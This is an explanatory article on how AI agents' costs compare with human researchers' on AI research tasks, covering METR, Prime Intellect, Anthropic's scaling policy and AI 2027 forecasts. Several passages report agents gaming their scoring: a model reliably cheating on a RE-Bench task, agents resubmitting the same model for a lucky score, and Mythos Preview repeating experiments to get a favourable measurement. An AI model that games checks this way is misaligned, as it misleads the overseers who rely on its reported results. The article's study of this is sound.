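That check can't rule out that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models on the speedrun itself, though neither company has disclosed doing so. METR is inconsistent about the effect of such training. In one place it expects the agent's early returns to be too high, and in another it expects the horizon to be too short. The starting code already contained some AI-made improvements, which should make the agents look worse.

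### Teams and newer models

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* suggests that the study's biggest limitation may be that it didn't test people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it. If people choose well when to use an agent, a person and an agent together should do at least as well as either alone, but an earlier METR study found that AI tools could make people less productive.

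METR has since studied human-AI teams in a pilot, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. This shows how many human hours a newer model saves a team, but not whether the team is more cost-effective than a person or an agent alone.

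Newer models have replaced all six that METR tested in July, and METR does not appear to have repeated the dollar comparison with the newer ones. It has used Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of the competition, to assess Anthropic's models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on it in September. In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on the speedrun.

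The closest thing to a public rerun comes from the AI company Prime Intellect, which used a different track of the speedrun. Contestants on this track try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps rather than the shortest time, and may change little besides the optimizer and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents, running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 experiments. Opus lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, but both agents relied on ideas that people had published. At $2 an hour, the GPUs would have cost $28,000. Prime Intellect's real cost was lower because it used otherwise idle machines, but the cost would be higher for a company whose researchers are queuing for GPUs.

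In August 2026, Prime Intellect ran 18 models without internet access to see how far they could close the gap between a 3,290-step starting point and the human record of 2,600 steps. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Fable 5's best result after 24 hours closed 41% of the gap, compared with 16% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 went on to close 82% in 8.7 days. It ran 811 experiments, according to the results table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

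Prime Intellect did not estimate what the human improvements cost, so its results can't give an expenditure horizon. Each model's result is also the best of several runs, usually at least three, and excludes the cost of the other runs. Still, a model that keeps improving for a week should have a longer horizon than one that levels off in a day. Fable 5's winning methods all resembled ones already in the literature, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new ideas came from the models or from the design of the test.

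## How the cost gap is used in arguments about automating AI research

People who study AI risk care about these prices because of an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's attempt at a research task costs much less than a person's, so an AI company can buy a great many attempts.
2. With enough attempts, agents can do the work that researchers do now.
3. More research work speeds up AI progress, which produces better agents, and the cycle repeats.

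The 2024 results directly support the claim about price. For agents to take over researchers' work, extra attempts must also succeed on real research problems, and someone must be able to pick out the good results. RE-Bench offers some evidence of this, but only for self-contained problems with a score. The claim about faster progress also depends on labour being what limits research. If AI companies are short of computers for experiments, cheaper labour will help much less.

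### Price as a condition in safety policies

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks listing the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. One such ability is automating AI research, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include cost in their definitions of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the threshold at models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". A doubling of the pace of AI progress also meets the threshold if automation is a plausible cause.

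The price condition, which allows an agent to cost up to five times as much as an expert, is generous. In 2024, an agent's attempt on RE-Bench cost a fifteenth of an expert's, so it could have cost 75 times as much and still met the condition. Models remain below the threshold because it also requires them to replace the whole research staff, which they can't yet do.

Anthropic has revised the threshold several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 the company admitted that ruling out the entry-level threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) then clarified that doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one,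 which is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. Since July, the pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over three model generations without much help from AI, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

METR relates its expenditure horizon to companies' definitions of automated AI research. It says many of these definitions will have been met if agents become more cost-effective than people at every budget, across all of frontier AI research. On the NanoGPT speedrun, people were still more cost-effective at budgets above a few thousand dollars.

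### RE-Bench in the AI 2027 forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, used RE-Bench to estimate dates for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", which they define partly by cost. A company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

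One of their two methods starts from the date when agents will average 1.5 on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, which they think is about what the best person could score in eight hours. They dropped the Scaling Law Experiment because agents can do well on it by luck, and the task that bans division because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. The agent's compute may not cost more than a person's wages for the task. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. We can't tell from Opus 4.6's 97% pass rate whether that prediction came true, because a pass requires only an average human score, and the median eight-hour attempt scored 0.66.

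The method then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between such an agent and a superhuman coder, including longer projects, larger codebases and work without a score. For the cost and speed gap, Lifland's median estimate was 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 rate, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 13.5. Each is under a fifth of the total if the medians are simply added up.

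None of them assumed that agents would stay cheap. Jurkovic expected the first systems able to do the work to cost more per hour than an engineer until their price fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Lifland looked at how fast prices had fallen on RE-Bench, where the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months after the older version, matched its performance at about a tenth of the cost. He discounted that figure because the jump between the two models was unusually large.

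The other method extends METR's time-horizon trend and uses the cost gap directly. In METR's data, agents cost about a thirtieth as much as people in the median case, and perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much on average. Because agents were already cheaper and faster than people, Lifland and Jurkovic cut their allowance for cost and speed from 6.9 months to four. This shift of about three months is small compared with the forecast's uncertainty, since Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039.

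They later found mistakes and published a correction in December 2025. In the corrected version, the speed of agents counts for more than the number of agents, and one agent working 30 times as fast is worth 30<sup>2</sup> = 900 agents at normal speed. Thirty times as many agents, each 30 times as fast, therefore provide 27,000 times as much labour, and closing the gap takes between 0.7 and 1.9 years. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, which moved the median by about nine months. Lifland's median under the RE-Bench method had already moved from December 2028 to March 2030 after other changes in May 2025.

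Benchmark scores seem to have been easier to predict than what will happen after agents master the benchmarks, which forecasters still disagree about. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research, including RE-Bench. FutureSearch's forecasters argue in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that an agent could master RE-Bench and still be very far from a superhuman coder, because it would have shown only that it can write about 500 lines of code in a controlled environment. Their median date for a superhuman coder was 2032.

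### What Anthropic's staff reported in 2026

More recent forecasts rely less on benchmarks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a follow-up to AI 2027, adds a model based on uplift, meaning how much more people get done with AI than without it. The update also estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace AI 2027 predicted.

The most discussed uplift figure comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which assesses the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with having no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4×. The company still estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, partly because testing promising ideas at scale takes compute. It thought doubling the speed of progress would require an uplift roughly ten times as large.

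Those two figures imply steeply diminishing returns. If progress grows as a fixed power *a* of uplift, then a doubling at 40× means that

40<sup>a</sup> = 2, so a ≈ 0.19,

and an uplift of 4× makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed something very similar a year earlier. They supposed that a 50% rise in productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15%, and they attributed half of all AI progress to algorithms. That makes 7.5% overall, or an *a* of about 0.18. The agreement is reassuring only up to a point, since both numbers rest on judgement.

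The 4× figure is also uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar median from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, but adds that the true figure was probably somewhat lower. In an earlier survey on Opus 4.6, quoted in a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, 16 respondents estimated gains ranging from 30% to 700%. In that post, Redwood Research argues that such surveys are among the best available evidence on how close AI companies are to automating research, and complains that the public can't tell what the 4× means.

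METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses an Anthropic report on Opus 4.6 and weaker models, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thinks Anthropic overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before it is fully automated.

By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting early signs that AI was accelerating its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company considers its internal research significantly faster with AI, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic may also have more capable models than its public ones. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appears to be more powerful than Mythos.

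### Agents as alignment researchers

A newer price comparison comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour in inference and paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agent's cost is 2.7% of the human rate, close to the 3% in METR's data.

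The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and giving in to a user's false belief. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, got a score and tried again. It could also see the other agents' results. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

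For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents running for that long use about $128 of inference, while eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200. Even at $4 an hour each, five GPUs would raise the agents' total to only about $256.

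The contest was uneven, though, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas each winning agent method was the best of about 150. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved safety while leaving the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. The experiment shows that agents can search cheaply once someone has supplied the benchmarks, as the RE-Bench results also suggested.

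In an earlier Anthropic project, agents cost less per hour than human researchers would but more in total. The agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. Anthropic reports that they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22 an hour. At $150 an hour, two people working a 40-hour week would cost $12,000. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

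### If experiments are the bottleneck

Cheap labour is worth less to a company the more it depends on its GPUs. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments to finish, agents that did everything else instantly would make it only twice as fast, and running more of them would not speed it up further.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much less. If agents cost 3% as much as researchers, a company could buy 33 times as much labour with its wage bill. With the exponent *a* at 0.19, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast, even if the agents could do everything that researchers do. But the company would be buying more agents rather than faster ones. By the rule in Lifland and Jurkovic's correction, 33 agents are worth one that works √33 ≈ 5.7 times as fast, so progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent is too uncertain for these numbers to be exact,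 and an AI company can spend far more than its wage bill. Still, making labour about 30 times cheaper could easily less than double the rate of progress.

In May 2025, Lifland modelled this more carefully by combining labour with compute and assuming that each doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. This also pushed back his median forecast, by eight months in the RE-Bench method and 13 months in the other.

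One reply is that labour can save compute. Researchers with cheap help can plan experiments more carefully, test ideas on smaller models and rewrite their training code so that the same GPUs do more. Agents are very good at some of this. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3× in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

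This helps less when the code is already efficient. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had been optimising the code for almost two years, METR's best agent gained about 1.5%. AI companies also have strong reasons to optimise their most expensive training code, so 52× is a poor guide to what agents could save there.

*When AI builds itself* replies more broadly that most progress comes from patient trial and error rather than flashes of insight, and that agents excel at trial and error. But Anthropic also writes in it that large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run, and this claim is nearly the same as the objection.

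### Research without a score

Agents on RE-Bench rely heavily on the scoring program. FutureSearch's forecasters note that the agents ran it 25 to 37 times an hour, while the human experts ran it about three times an hour. When a task has no scoring program, a person has to judge the results.

The time researchers spend judging an agent's attempts can quickly use up the saving. At Chen and colleagues' rates, an eight-hour attempt costs $32 for an agent and $1,200 for a researcher. If a researcher needs an hour to judge each of the agent's attempts, the cost per attempt rises to $182, and seven attempts cost more than having the researcher do the work. Sixteen attempts, as in best-of-16, would cost $2,912. A further cut in token prices would make little difference to research that needs this much review, because $150 of the $182 pays for the researcher's time.

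In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. A company could then believe that its next model was safe when it wasn't, and buying more of the same research wouldn't correct the mistake.

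Chen and colleagues suggest having people build the benchmarks while agents search for methods that do well on them. This spreads the cost of human judgement over many methods. If a benchmark takes a researcher two weeks, it costs $12,000, or $80 for each of the 150 or so methods that the agents try. But people can't build a benchmark for a failure they haven't noticed, and some failures may appear only after days of work by an agent, which makes each test slow and expensive.

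Scores can also mislead because agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but the agents did little to avoid detection.

Agents might also become capable of judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. This is progress, but the comparison favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly.

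### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions, a small codebase and a definite end. Mythos Preview's system card shows that a model can do well on such tasks and still be far from replacing a researcher. The model beat the thresholds for eight hours of human work on every task in Anthropic's research suite, and Anthropic concluded that the suite could no longer help rule out dangerous abilities. Yet only one of 18 staff members thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it.

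The staff said the model's main weaknesses included handling week-long ambiguous tasks and checking its own work. It once wrote a technical tutorial with several factual errors, and the user kept finding more even after twice asking it to check. In another case, it finished an optimisation task and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic also looked into early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found them less significant than reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

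However, messiness may only delay agents. Jurkovic compared results on METR's messier and cleaner tasks. For tasks of under an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks in February 2025 was one that models had exceeded on clean tasks 15 months earlier. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. If the lag stays near a year, it would only slightly change a forecast that spans decades.

Claude has since shown signs of catching up. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding work at Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude did the grading. Anthropic's view of whether its models can replace its staff has changed less. It still placed Mythos 5.1 "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in its later assessment of the model.
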